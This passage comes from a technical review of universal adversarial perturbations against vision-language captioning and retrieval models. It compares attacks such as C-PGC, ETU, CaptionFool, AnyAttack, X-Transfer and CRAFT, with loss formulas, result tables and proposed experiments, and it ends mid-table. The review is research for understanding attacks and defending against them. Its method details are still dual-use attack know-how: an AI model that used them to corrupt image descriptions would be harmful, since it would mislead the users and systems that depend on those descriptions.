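Fang and colleagues' captioning results better isolate the effect of the model. They kept BLIP as the victim and changed the surrogate. The relative drop in CIDEr was 31% with ALBEF, 33% with TCL, and 53% with BLIP itself. Assuming that they used one source dataset throughout, the drop was 20 to 22 percentage points smaller when the attacker lacked access to the victim. Zhang and colleagues' attacks also lacked this access, so the surrogate could account for a large part of their weakness on COCO even if the change of dataset had no effect.

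### A patch learned on 20 photographs

Parekh's CaptionFool reports the highest success rate after a change of dataset. It learned each universal patch perturbation on about 20 Flickr photographs and tested it on 50 COCO photographs, with BLIP as both the surrogate and the victim. The attack was targeted, and success appears to mean that the caption contained the attacker's chosen word. With seven patches, the reported average success rates for three groups of target words were 94% to 96%.

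The individual results give slightly different averages from those reported. They average 93% for the group with a reported average of 96%, and 94% over all 28 targets. The difference is larger with three patches, where the reported averages are 46% to 61% but the individual results average 43%.

A success rate measured on 50 pictures is imprecise. If an attack succeeds on 47 of them (94%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 98%, and for 48 successes from about 87% to 99%. Testing 28 targets doesn't solve the problem, because Parekh appears to have used the same 50 pictures for all of them. If those pictures were unusually easy to attack, the success rates would be too high for every target. The individual success rates with seven patches ranged from 82% to 100%.

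It is also unclear which dataset the perturbations came from. Parekh names Flickr30k as the source of the 20 pictures when describing the data, but calls them Flickr8k pictures when describing the experiments. Since Flickr30k extends Flickr8k, some photographs could belong to both. The result supports transfer from a few Flickr photographs to COCO, but it can't be counted as a result for either Flickr dataset in particular.

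The perturbation is very different from the faint changes in the other experiments, because Parekh gives no limit on how much each pixel inside the patches may change. The attack that CaptionFool builds on has no such limit either. A patch can therefore be a conspicuous block of colours that bears little resemblance to the photograph around it. This may be why 20 pictures were enough. If the patches dominate the output of BLIP's encoder, the rest of the picture matters less, and so does the dataset it came from. A perturbation limited to 12/255 has to work with what is already in the picture, so it could depend much more on the source dataset.

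Parekh also tuned the attack on 50 other Flickr pictures but doesn't report the success rate on them, so readers can't tell whether success fell between Flickr and COCO. The paper also has no perturbation learned on COCO to serve as the in-domain control.

With seven patches, the missing control matters less than usual because the attack is already close to the maximum. No control could succeed on more than 100% of the COCO pictures, so the dataset transfer gap is at most

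$$G\le 100\%-94\%=6\ \text{percentage points}$$

before allowing for chance, and at most about 16 points if the true success rate is at the bottom of the interval for 47 out of 50. With three patches, the average success rate of 43% would allow a gap of up to 57 points. Repeating the three-patch attack with 20 COCO training pictures would therefore say more about the effect of the source dataset than another near-perfect result with seven.

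## How much the choice of source dataset matters

The captioning experiments lack an in-domain control, so the best evidence about how much the source dataset matters comes from retrieval, in which the model writes no captions. Fang and colleagues learned C-PGC perturbations on Flickr30k and on COCO, then tested them on both datasets.

When the victim model had to retrieve the caption for an image, switching the source dataset changed the average attack success rate by about one percentage point, while switching the test dataset changed it by about 20. Most of that 20-point difference probably comes from how researchers score retrieval. The choice of surrogate models matters far more than the source dataset for both captioning and retrieval.

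### The C-PGC experiment

C-PGC trains its generator on captioned pictures. Leaving out the resized and noisy copies of each picture that the method also uses, training lowers

$$L=\log\frac{\sum_j s(v+\delta,t_j)}{\sum_j s(v+\delta,t_j)+\sum_j s(v+\delta,t'_j)}-\lambda\,\|f(v+\delta)-f(v)\|_2$$

Here $\delta$ is the universal perturbation, $v$ is a picture, $t_j$ are its own captions, and $t'_j$ are captions of another picture, chosen from a random batch because they fit $v$ worst. The function $s$ is the surrogate's score for how well a picture and a caption match, with higher scores for better matches, and $f$ is the surrogate's image encoder. Lowering the first term makes the wrong captions fit better than the right ones. The second term, weighted by $\lambda=0.1$, moves the encoder's output away from its output for the clean picture.

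Another generator, trained the same way, produces a single word that replaces the most influential word in every caption. The full attack can therefore change the picture by up to 12/255 and the caption by one word. The source dataset supplies the pictures, their captions and the wrong captions, so changing it changes all three.

The comparison uses 30,000 source pictures from each dataset, which is about the size of Flickr30k's whole training set but only about a quarter of COCO's. Because the samples are the same size, it compares the content of the pictures and captions. It doesn't show whether using all of COCO would make a better source.

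The success rate is the share of correct first choices that the attack turns into wrong ones. With ALBEF as the surrogate and TCL as the victim, the rates for finding the caption were:

| | Tested on Flickr30k | Tested on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on Flickr30k | 62.11% | 81.46% |
| Learned on COCO | 58.90% | 82.49% |

Each perturbation slightly outperformed the other on the dataset it was learned on, by 3.2 points on Flickr30k and 1.0 on COCO. Testing on COCO instead of Flickr30k raised both perturbations' success rates by 19 to 24 points. The one learned on Flickr30k rose from 62% to 81%. This rise comes from the test dataset, not from remarkable transfer, because the perturbation learned on COCO does just as well on COCO.

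ALBEF and TCL are only one pair. Fang and colleagues used six models, each as surrogate and as victim, which gives 36 combinations. The averages are:

| | Flickr30k to Flickr30k | COCO to Flickr30k | COCO to COCO | Flickr30k to COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the caption, all 36 pairs | 44.7% | 43.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Surrogate and victim the same (6 pairs) | 89.3% | 84.5% | 96.2% | 94.6% |
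| Surrogate and victim different (30 pairs) | 35.8% | 35.3% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| Finding the picture, all 36 pairs | 59.6% | 58.4% | 69.4% | 69.3% |

Over all 36 pairs, the dataset transfer gap for finding the caption is 1.3 points from COCO to Flickr30k and −0.7 points from Flickr30k to COCO. In the simple model of source and test effects, the average of the two gaps, 0.3 points, is the advantage of learning on the test dataset. Flickr30k was the better source by about 1 point, and COCO was easier to attack by about 20 points.

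The advantage is about 3 points when the attacker has access to the victim, and it disappears when the surrogate is a different model. This is likely because a perturbation can exploit how a particular model handles the pictures in its source dataset. Another model handles them differently, so the attacker loses that benefit whichever dataset the pictures came from.

### Where the source made a difference

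The choice of source dataset had some large effects that the averages don't show, most clearly for X-VLM, another model that matches pictures with text. When X-VLM was both surrogate and victim, success on Flickr30k fell from 93.29% with a Flickr30k source to 79.98% with a COCO source. On COCO, the COCO source did better by 3 points. But when the same perturbations attacked the other five models on Flickr30k, the source changed success by less than 2 points for each model.

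Most of the other large differences don't come from a match between source and test dataset. With ALBEF as the surrogate and BLIP as the victim, the Flickr30k perturbation was better on both datasets, by 9.8 points on Flickr30k and 9.7 on COCO. With BLIP as the surrogate and X-VLM as the victim, the COCO perturbation was better on both, by 5 and 11 points.

For five of the six surrogates, one source dataset was better on both test datasets, averaged over the six victims. Flickr30k was better for ALBEF and both versions of CLIP, and COCO was better for TCL and BLIP. Only X-VLM did better with whichever source matched the test dataset. Because the better source varies from one surrogate to the next, chance in training may explain much of the difference. The 36 pairs use only 12 perturbations, two per surrogate, and a second training run might have reversed some of the results.

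Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, ran a smaller comparison with universal patches. They learned one patch from 1,000 COCO training pictures and another from 1,000 Flickr30k training pictures. The surrogate for both was a copy of BEiT3, an image-and-text model, fine-tuned on COCO. They then attacked this copy and a second one fine-tuned on Flickr30k. The relative drops in how often the victim found the right picture for a caption were:

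| Victim fine-tuned on | Tested on | Patch learned on COCO | Patch learned on Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| COCO | Flickr30k | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| Flickr30k | COCO | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Flickr30k | Flickr30k | 79.2% | 86.6% |

The choice of source dataset changed the results by 4 to 7 points on Flickr30k and about 1 point on COCO. Switching to the victim fine-tuned on Flickr30k weakened the attacks more, by 6 to 14 points, partly because the attacker no longer had access to the model under attack. These patches are also so strong that several results are close to the maximum, which limits how much the source could affect them.

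### Why COCO looks easier to attack

ETU's success rate also differs between the test datasets, as C-PGC's did by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to learn a single ETU perturbation from Flickr30k's test pictures, then tested it on both Flickr30k and COCO. When the victim model had to find a picture's caption, the attack succeeded 13% of the time on Flickr30k and 32% on COCO against ALBEF, and 19% and 34% against TCL. The perturbation did worse on Flickr30k even though it was learned from that dataset.

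The pattern has exceptions. When Fang and colleagues ran ETU themselves, with ALBEF as the surrogate and TCL as the target, the success rate was slightly lower on COCO (27%) than on the other dataset (30%). They also ran GAP, an older generator attack, but for two of the surrogates its results on both datasets are identical to the second decimal. This suggests a copying error, which would make GAP's averages understate any difference between the datasets.

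COCO's pictures may really be easier to disturb, but retrieval on COCO is also a harder task. On the usual test sets of 1,000 and 5,000 pictures, which Zheng and colleagues also use, the model has to pick from 5,000 captions for Flickr30k and 25,000 for COCO. Under attack, the model's first choice is wrong when

$$\max_j s(v+\delta,t'_j)>\max_i s(v+\delta,t_i)$$

where $t_i$ are the picture's own captions and $t'_j$ now stands for all the others. Adding captions of other pictures can only raise the left side. With 24,995 wrong captions instead of 4,995, one of them is more likely to come close to the right one, so a smaller disturbance is enough. Even without an attack, one version of CLIP ranked a right caption first for 78.6% of Flickr30k pictures but only 50.2% of COCO pictures.

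Zheng and colleagues make the same argument about classification, where fewer categories leave more room between them. Their own patch is poor evidence for this because it reduced the accuracy of one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, to about chance regardless of the number of categories. AdvCLIP, a weaker patch attack they also tested, provides better evidence. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small pictures sorted into 10 and 100 categories. Across three versions of CLIP, AdvCLIP lowered accuracy by 9% to 27% of the clean value on CIFAR-10 and by 49% to 90% on CIFAR-100.

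Other figures from the C-PGC experiment allow a rough correction for the number of captions. Coming in the top five of a list is about as hard as coming first in a list one-fifth as long. Fang and colleagues report that on COCO, perturbations learned there pushed every correct caption out of the top five in 48.3% of cases on average. The comparable rate for first place on Flickr30k was 44.7%, so the correction shrinks the difference between the datasets from 19 points to less than 4.

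The correction is only approximate, because a correct caption ranked fifth on the long list might still not rank first on a shorter one, but it suggests that the number of captions explains most of the difference. Repeating the retrieval test on 1,000 randomly chosen COCO test images would settle the question without learning new perturbations.

### Few source pictures, or none

If the content of the source dataset hardly matters, its size might not matter much either. Zheng and colleagues, with full access to CLIP, used only 1,000 Flickr30k training pictures to learn a patch covering 3% of the picture. The patch cut the share of pictures for which one version of CLIP ranked a correct caption first from 78.6% to 0.5% on Flickr30k and from 50.2% to 0.4% on COCO. Parekh's CaptionFool needed only about 20 photographs. But both attacks use conspicuous patches, so these results are weak evidence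 of how many pictures a faint perturbation needs.

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence, and theirs is for captioning. They tested several universal perturbations, all with a budget of 12/255, on four multimodal models (BLIP-2, OpenFlamingo, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4). Two of the older methods, GD-UAP and TRM-UAP, use no source images, only the parameters of an image classifier. The table gives the relative drop in CIDEr, averaged over the four models. For the older attacks, they report the best result from the versions they tried.

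| Attack | Source pictures | Captions on COCO | Captions on Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM-UAP | None | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| GD-UAP | None | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| C-PGC | Flickr30k or COCO | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| ETU | Flickr30k | 15.1% | 14.6% |
| X-Transfer's loss, one surrogate | ImageNet | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| X-Transfer, 16 surrogates | ImageNet | 32.2% | 28.0% |
| X-Transfer, 32 surrogates | ImageNet | 37.2% | 32.4% |
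| X-Transfer, 64 surrogates | ImageNet | 43.9% | 37.5% |

GD-UAP achieved about 70% of C-PGC's effect without using any source images. Against BLIP-2, the two were nearly equal, with drops of 12.3% and 13.0%, respectively, on COCO and 12.6% and 11.8% on Flickr30k.

ETU did about as well as C-PGC or slightly better, though it probably used only about 1,000 source images, compared with 30,000 for C-PGC. The methods differ in their losses and surrogates, so this doesn't prove that more images wouldn't help. A fair test would run one method with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 images from the same dataset.

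In Huang and colleagues' retrieval tests on COCO, the choice of surrogate model could matter more than whether the attack had source images. The better version of TRM-UAP, which uses no source images, lowered the rate of finding the matching caption by 34.9%. C-PGC lowered it by 24.3% when trained on COCO with a ResNet-101 surrogate, and did better than TRM-UAP only when the surrogate was a transformer.

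### Larger and more varied sources

The largest source dataset in these experiments comes from the web. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a generator on LAION's roughly 400 million web pictures, without using their text. AnyAttack is a targeted attack, and its target is a picture instead of a sentence. The generator receives CLIP's vector for a target picture $x$ and produces a perturbation $\delta$. Training adjusts the generator so that, for an unrelated picture $x_r$,

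$$f(x_r+\delta)\approx f(x)$$

The perturbation might then make the encoder represent a photograph of a street as it would one of a giraffe. The same perturbation should work on any picture, but each target needs its own perturbation.

After this training, the researchers fine-tuned the generator on a smaller dataset for each test. For captioning they used COCO, with a budget of 16/255. They took 1,000 COCO pictures as targets and added the perturbations to 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They then compared the victim's captions with the human captions of the *target* pictures, so a higher CIDEr score means a more successful attack:

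| Victim | AttackVLM-ii | SASD-WS-MSE | AnyAttack | AnyAttack with two extra surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 3.4 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| BLIP | 3.4 | 12.4 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

AttackVLM-ii and SASD-WS-MSE are earlier attacks that don't use web-scale training. AnyAttack was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures but didn't beat SASD-WS-MSE on any of the four victims. It scored higher only with two extra surrogates, both trained on ImageNet, and its lead against BLIP was just 0.6. The highest score, 20.3, is far below the roughly 130 that BLIP reaches on clean COCO pictures, so most captions probably described the target poorly. They may still have described the original picture wrongly, but these scores don't measure that.

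The researchers tested whether web-scale training helped, but only for retrieval on COCO. A generator trained on LAION and then fine-tuned performed best, and one trained from scratch did much worse. This is the strongest evidence here for a large source dataset, but it doesn't separate the effect of more varied pictures from the effect of more training. At 600 pictures on each of three processors for 520,000 steps, the generator processed about 936 million pictures, counting repeats, while the fine-tuning, at twenty passes through COCO's usual training set, would cover only about 2.3 million. Training on COCO alone for 520,000 steps would show how much the variety contributed. Some web pictures are also copies of COCO pictures, though probably too few to explain a large difference.

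Huang and colleagues' X-Transfer attack instead adds variety through the surrogates. At each step, it uses only 4, 8 or 16 encoders from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders. It favours those that the perturbation currently fools least, but still selects some it has rarely used. The loss uses no captions, and minimising it lowers the similarity between an encoder's outputs for the clean and altered pictures.

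The source dataset was ImageNet throughout, so better source images can't explain why the captioning results rose from 18.7% to 43.9% on COCO and from 18.7% to 37.5% on Flickr30k. With 64 surrogates, X-Transfer did two to three times as much damage as ETU, which was trained on captioned Flickr30k photographs. Huang and colleagues also report that X-Transfer's success doesn't depend on the source dataset, and they conclude that the surrogates are the main factor.

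Data still matters indirectly, because each surrogate has its own training dataset. Replacing one CLIP encoder with another may change hundreds of millions of images, compared with the thousands that change when an attacker replaces Flickr30k with COCO. The encoders that X-Transfer selected most often were trained on several different web collections, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this variety helps. They also found that encoders trained on remote-sensing images produced perturbations that look like such images.

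### From retrieval to captioning

The source dataset probably has a small effect on captioning too, because in both tasks the perturbation disrupts the image encoder, before the model compares or writes any text. When Fang and colleagues attacked BLIP on COCO with perturbations learned on the same dataset, the attacks on retrieval succeeded 59% of the time with ALBEF as the surrogate, 62% with TCL and 92% with BLIP. In their captioning test, CIDEr fell by 31%, 33% and 53% respectively, a little over half as much each time. If the same ratio held for a change of source dataset, a 3-point difference in retrieval would correspond to less than 2 points in captioning.

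These figures also weakly suggest that the captioning perturbations, whose source dataset is unreported, came from COCO. The perturbations learned on Flickr30k had retrieval success rates of 69%, 64% and 83%, which fit the three captioning results less well.

The ETU results are a more direct check. If learning on Flickr30k gave ETU an advantage there, it should lower CIDEr more on Flickr30k than on COCO, unless Flickr30k captions are harder to disturb. On average, it lowered CIDEr by 14.6% on Flickr30k and 15.1% on COCO. The perturbation learned on ImageNet with one surrogate did equally well on both datasets, so there is no sign that Flickr30k is harder for an attack of this strength. However, four victims are too few to rule out a difference of a few points, since the ImageNet perturbation's results for single victims differed between the two datasets by up to 6 points in either direction.

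The 20-point effect of the test dataset should not carry over to captioning, because a captioning model doesn't choose from a list that is longer on COCO. In Huang and colleagues' captioning results, the average drops on the two datasets differ by less than 2 points for the weaker attacks and by 4 to 6 points for X-Transfer with several surrogates. Part of that difference could come from CIDEr, whose weights and references change with the dataset.

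An attacker with full access to the captioning model may still benefit from a matching source dataset, since C-PGC had its 3-point advantage in retrieval under full access. The retrieval rates also include the effect of the changed word, which is not part of an attack on captioning. A direct test would be to train perturbations on equal numbers of Flickr30k and COCO training images, with BLIP and then ALBEF as the surrogate, and score BLIP's captions on both test sets. Because the differences are so small, each perturbation would need several training runs.

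## Which differences in content make captions easier to break

The source dataset seems to matter little, so differences in attack success between test datasets should come mostly from the test pictures, their reference captions or the victim model's training. These differences were small on average in Huang and colleagues' captioning tests, but a particular kind of content could still have a large effect, because opposing effects can cancel out in an average.

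The evidence for particular causes is uneven:

| Possible cause | Evidence in the experiments described here |
|---|---|
| Resizing | Direct captioning test, combined with padding |
| Blur | Direct captioning test, but the blur came after the attack |
| Size and number of objects | Indirect, from captioning attacks confined to one object |
| Kind of object | A breakdown that combines captioning with three other tasks |
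| People or other objects | Captioning averages by dataset, and a breakdown for another task |
| Distance from the victim's training data | Captioning averages by dataset |
| Rare objects, text, framing, caption length | Reasoning only |

### Fragile pictures and fragile scores

A picture is fragile if a small perturbation makes its caption false. How far the caption's score then falls is a separate measure, because it also depends on how similarly people described the picture. Suppose five people described a photograph of a tennis player serving in nearly the same words, and the victim model's correct caption scores 2.0 on CIDEr. Another photograph shows a busy street that everyone described differently, so an equally correct caption scores 0.6. If an attack makes both captions completely wrong and both scores fall to 0.1, the tennis picture loses 1.9 and the street loses only 0.5, even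 though the attack broke both captions.

For a whole dataset, let $B$ be 1 if a picture's caption breaks and 0 if it doesn't, let $c$ be its clean score, and let $f$ be the score of a broken caption. If unbroken captions keep their scores, the average drop is

$$\bar D=\pi\,(\bar c-f)+\operatorname{cov}(B,c)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of captions that break and $\bar c$ is the average clean score. A dataset with obvious scenes has a high $\bar c$, so its score drops further even if $\pi$ is the same. The covariance is negative if obvious scenes are also harder to break.

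They may well be, because the victim is probably more confident about them. When the victim writes a word $w$, its margin over the runner-up $w'$ is

$$m=\log p(w\mid x)-\log p(w'\mid x)$$

If the victim always picks the likeliest word, the perturbation changes that word once it pushes the word's margin over the next likeliest one below zero. This margin is probably larger for "tennis" than for a half-hidden object. Researchers could test this by recording the margins on clean pictures and checking whether they predict which captions break. Unlike CIDEr, the margin doesn't depend on reference captions.

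Wu and colleagues varied how many partial sentences the victim model kept while it searched for a caption, though they didn't sort their results by confidence. Keeping a few more didn't protect the caption. The relative drop in CIDEr on COCO was between 45% and 48% whether the model kept one, two, three or four.

### Size and number of objects

*One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CrossVLAD, a benchmark built from 3,000 COCO pictures. An attack has to make the victim model mistake one object for another, such as a cat for a dog, in four tasks: captioning the picture, detecting all its objects, naming the object in a given region and locating a named object. The attack succeeds at captioning if the caption contains the new object's name but not the old one's.

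The CRAFT attack computes a separate perturbation for each picture with full access to the victim model. With perturbations limited to 16/255, it succeeded on captions 76.5% of the time against Florence-2, and 66.2% and 39.4% of the time against two other models. On clean pictures the rate was at most 0.5%, so the new object's name almost never appeared by chance.

These rates apply only to prominent objects. Zhao and colleagues kept pictures in which the object filled 10% to 50% of the area and at least three of the five human captions mentioned it. They also allowed at most five object instances per picture. These filters make it clear what the attack should change, but they remove most of the variation that a study of object size or number would need.

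It isn't obvious whether large objects should be easier to attack. If the attacker changes only the pixels of the object, a small perturbation can lower the victim's margin by at most about

$$\varepsilon\sum_{k\in R}|g_k|$$

Here $R$ is the set of colour values in the object's region, and $g_k$ is how strongly value $k$ affects the margin. Doubling an object's area doubles the number of terms in the sum. But a larger object also gives the victim more evidence, so the margin may be larger before the attack.

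In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the picture an attack needs to change. They attacked Florence-2 on CrossVLAD with a perturbation limit of 32/255. A standard gradient attack succeeded on 62.5% of captions when it could change the whole picture and 60.1% when it could change only the object. For their own attack, which evolves a population of perturbations, the rates were 79.0% and 70.7%. Attacks limited to the object therefore kept about 90% or more of their success rate, even though the object filled at most half the picture.

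This fits Wu and colleagues' observation that their generator, which could change any pixel, put most of its perturbation on the main object and almost none on sky or ground. The surroundings still contributed something, since the caption describes the whole scene. Lin and colleagues suggest that small or largely hidden objects may weaken their attack, but they didn't measure this.

The number of objects in a picture could affect what kind of error an attack causes. If a picture shows only a dog and the attack hides it from the victim model, almost any object the caption names will be wrong. If the picture also contains a bench and a bicycle, the model can describe those instead, and its caption would still be true, though it would score worse against references that mention the dog. An untargeted attack could therefore lower scores equally on COCO and on a dataset of simpler scenes while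 producing fewer false captions on COCO.

To isolate the effect of object size, researchers could paste the same object into the same background at several sizes. They would attack each version twice, once allowing changes to the whole object and once to only a fixed number of its pixels. Comparing the results would separate the effect of giving the attacker more pixels to change from that of giving the captioning model more visual evidence. To isolate the effect of the number of objects, they could remove the secondary objects one at a time, attack each version, and have people judge whether the resulting captions are true.

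### Some objects are easier to swap than others

On CrossVLAD, Zhao and colleagues found that CRAFT generally succeeded more often when the two objects being swapped belonged to the same category, such as two animals or two vehicles. Swapping furniture for electronics was much harder, but swaps from vehicles to sports equipment and from animals to outdoor objects worked unexpectedly well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such objects may look alike or often appear together.

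This breakdown is limited evidence about captions because it counts a swap only if it succeeds in all four tasks. On Florence-2, 47.1% of swaps did so. When each task is counted separately, 76.5% succeeded in captioning and 56.5% in object detection. Some of the variation between categories could therefore come from detection, which also requires the new object's box to closely overlap the old one's.

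All 79 swaps in the benchmark's published list stay within a category, so the results for swaps between categories must come from additional tests. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many pictures those tests used.

An image can also be easy to attack even when it is hard to swap one object for another. In most of the failed swaps between categories, the attack still destroyed the original meaning but didn't produce the chosen object, so an attacker who only wanted a wrong caption would have succeeded. The breakdown therefore shows how hard it is to turn one particular object into another, whereas comparing datasets requires measuring how easily an attack produces any false caption.

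Lin and colleagues don't give success rates by pair of objects. They show successful examples, including cat to dog, train to airplane and umbrella to handbag, but examples chosen to illustrate an attack can't show which swaps are easiest. Rates by pair would be imprecise anyway. If 3,000 pictures were spread evenly over 79 pairs, each pair would have about 38, and a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Grouping the pairs into the 11 categories in the published list would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

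The two teams' results for CRAFT itself differ by more than that. Lin and colleagues report a captioning success rate of 53.0% on Florence-2, while Zhao and colleagues report 76.5%. A difference between objects would be convincing only if it appeared in both implementations.

Lin and colleagues do report how their attack's captioning success changed with the budget:

| Budget | Captions with the object swapped |
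|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.4% |
| 8/255 | 36.3% |
| 16/255 | 63.0% |
| 32/255 | 70.7% |
| 64/255 | 73.3% |

Quadrupling the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 64/255 added only about 10 points. The swap still failed in roughly a quarter of cases, so something other than perturbation size was limiting it. Sorting those failures by object, object size and the victim model's confidence would be a way to look for effects of content with little extra work, because the adversarial images already exist.

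### People and other objects

A perturbation learned on Flickr30k, with its many pictures of people, might work better on people than on other objects.

Zhang and colleagues tested their universal perturbations on visual grounding, in which a model has to find the region of a picture that a phrase describes. The perturbations came from Flickr30k, the victim was a version of ALBEF, and the test pictures came from RefCOCO+, a dataset built on COCO. By convention, RefCOCO+ has one test set of people and another of other objects. The table gives the relative drop in accuracy for the four attacks that change only the picture:

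| Attack | People, CLIP surrogate | Other objects, CLIP surrogate | People, ALBEF surrogate | Other objects, ALBEF surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | 3.9% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| SGA | 4.9% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| ETU | 9.1% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| FD-UAP | 7.0% | 5.6% | 9.4% | 18.4% |

With CLIP as the surrogate, the damage differed by about 2 points or less between the two test sets. With ALBEF, all four attacks damaged the grounding of other objects more than the grounding of people, by up to 9 points. Perturbations learned on a dataset full of people were therefore not consistently more effective against people.

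Zhang and colleagues' own attack, HRA, shows the opposite pattern. It lowered accuracy by 40% for people and 29% for other objects with CLIP, and by 44% and 37% with ALBEF. But HRA also changes a word in the phrase, and phrases about people may depend more on a single word, so these results can't show that pictures of people are easier to disturb.

Pictures of people may seem harder to attack than they are, because some wrong captions are still partly right. In two of Wu and colleagues' examples, the attacked caption replaces a dog with a person. A victim model that defaults to describing people when it misreads a picture will be wrong about most pictures of furniture, but on Flickr30k its caption may still share "a man" with the reference captions.

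This could explain why the Flickr8k generator did the least damage on Flickr30k by every metric except CIDEr, which gives little credit for common words such as "man". Counting how often such words appear in clean and attacked captions would test this. Researchers could then compare COCO pictures with and without people, since COCO's captions were all collected in the same way.

### Rare objects, text and unfamiliar pictures

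A victim model trained on few examples of an object should be less confident in naming it, so a smaller perturbation may change the name. If the model already misnames the object, the attack has no correct name to change. On a dataset of rare objects, an attack could therefore break correct captions easily but lower the average score only slightly. COCO's 80 object categories are a poor test of this because the dataset's creators chose everyday objects. A better test would divide the nocaps pictures that the model captions correctly by whether their main object belongs to those 80 categories, and compare how many captions break in each group.

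Reading text in a picture depends on fine detail, so one misread letter can make a caption wrong. Lin and colleagues list reading text among the abilities their experiments don't cover.

On TextCaps, CIDEr may exaggerate the damage because it gives a large weight to words that are rare in the dataset's references, as shop names usually are. Scoring the words read from the picture separately from the rest of the caption would show whether the text is more fragile. Researchers could also attack each photograph twice, once as it is and once with the lettering painted over, and compare the descriptions of everything else.

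Both problems may be examples of a broader pattern in which captions break more easily when a picture is very different from the victim model's training data. The average scores don't support this so far. BLIP-2 probably learned from COCO, as BLIP did, but Huang and colleagues' attack lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr more on COCO than on Flickr30k. If unfamiliar pictures were much more fragile, CIDEr should have dropped more on Flickr30k.

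Familiarity could still make individual captions harder to break, because COCO captions start from a higher clean score and have further to fall. Separating the effect of familiarity from that of the pictures themselves requires tuning one copy of a model on COCO and another on Flickr30k, then attacking both copies on both datasets. If distance from the training data matters, each copy should produce more false captions under attack on the dataset it was not tuned on. If one dataset simply has more fragile pictures, both copies should produce more false captions on that dataset.

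### Blur, framing and resizing

Wu and colleagues tested blur as a defence. They applied a Gaussian filter, which smooths a picture by mixing each pixel with its neighbours, to clean and attacked COCO pictures:

| Treatment before captioning | Clean CIDEr | CIDEr under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.021 | 0.535 | 48% |
| Gaussian filter | 0.887 | 0.508 | 43% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1.008 | 0.714 | 29% |

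With the blur filter, the attacked captions were slightly worse, but the relative drop was smaller because the clean score fell further. Looking only at the relative drop would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that blurring had protected the victim model.

In the filter test, the blur smoothed both the picture and the perturbation. With a blurred photograph from VizWiz-Captions, the attacker adds a sharp perturbation after the blur. The victim then has less detail to rely on, while the perturbation keeps its full strength, so naturally blurred photographs could be more fragile than the filter test suggests. To test this, one could blur sharp photographs by several amounts, then attack each version and count only the pictures that the victim captioned correctly before the attack.

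Poor framing may have a similar effect if it cuts off part of the object. It also changes the object's size, and an object may be harder to recognise at the edge than in the centre. Researchers could crop a well-framed photograph in steps, keeping the object's visible area constant in one series and letting it shrink in another.

Resizing has a clearer effect. Random resizing and padding lowered the CIDEr score of clean captions by only 0.013 but restored 0.179 of the 0.486 that the attack had removed. Wu and colleagues attribute the recovery to damage to the perturbation's pattern. Padding also moves the pattern, so the test doesn't show how much resizing would restore by itself.

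Whether resolution makes one dataset safer than another depends on when the attacker adds the perturbation. The original resolution hardly matters if the attacker shrinks every picture to the victim's input size before perturbing it. If the attacker perturbs the original file, shrinking it afterwards averages the changes to neighbouring pixels. Averaging $n$ independent changes reduces their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so shrinking a photograph from 640 pixels across to 384 would weaken the perturbation by a factor of about 1.7, and starting from 4,000 pixels would weaken it by a factor of about 10. Real perturbations have some coarse structure that shrinking would preserve, so these factors are upper estimates.

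A benchmark that perturbs small, already resized photographs may overstate the danger to someone who receives large photographs from a phone. Perturbing the same photograph at several original resolutions would measure the effect of resolution without changing the content.

### Length and variety of captions

A longer caption contains more claims, and an attack needs to make only one of them false. Suppose each claim stays correct under attack with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All five claims in a short caption then stay correct 77% of the time, but all ten in a longer caption do so only 60% of the time. The attack success rate would rise from 23% to 40%, although the error rate per claim is the same.

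Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Early errors can cause later ones, which would make long captions even worse, or the errors may cluster in a few badly disrupted captions. Studies can address this by reporting the share of false claims as well as the share of captions with any error. To separate the effect of length from that of the scene, researchers could ask a multimodal model for one sentence and then for a paragraph about the same picture, both before and after the attack.

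A small disturbance is also more likely to produce a harmless paraphrase when a scene has many good descriptions. Wu and colleagues used questionnaires to ask 70 people which of two captions best matched a picture, and 69 chose the original human caption over the attacked one. This suggests that the attacked captions shown were wrong, but Wu and colleagues don't say how many pictures they used or how they chose them, so the result can't show whether such scenes produce more harmless changes.

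### Perturbations that override the picture

Studies of image classifiers suggest that a picture's content might matter little to a universal perturbation. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) compared the class scores that a classifier gave to the clean picture, the perturbation alone, and the two added together. With targeted universal perturbations, the combined scores followed the perturbation's scores and had almost no correlation with the picture's. The paper concludes that the perturbation acts as a feature in its own right and the picture acts like noise added to it. Untargeted universal perturbations also influenced the combined scores more than the picture did.

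If captioning worked the same way, a universal perturbation should succeed about equally often on images of cats, buses and crowded streets. The attacked captions should also become alike, because the same perturbation would determine all of them.

The success of perturbations learned on very different pictures is often taken as support for this view. Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators on paintings, comics and chest X-rays, using a chest X-ray classifier as the surrogate, then attacked classifiers of ordinary photographs. The table gives the percentage of photographs whose predicted class changed at a budget of 16/255:

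| Source of the perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 33.8 | 25.8 | 23.3 |
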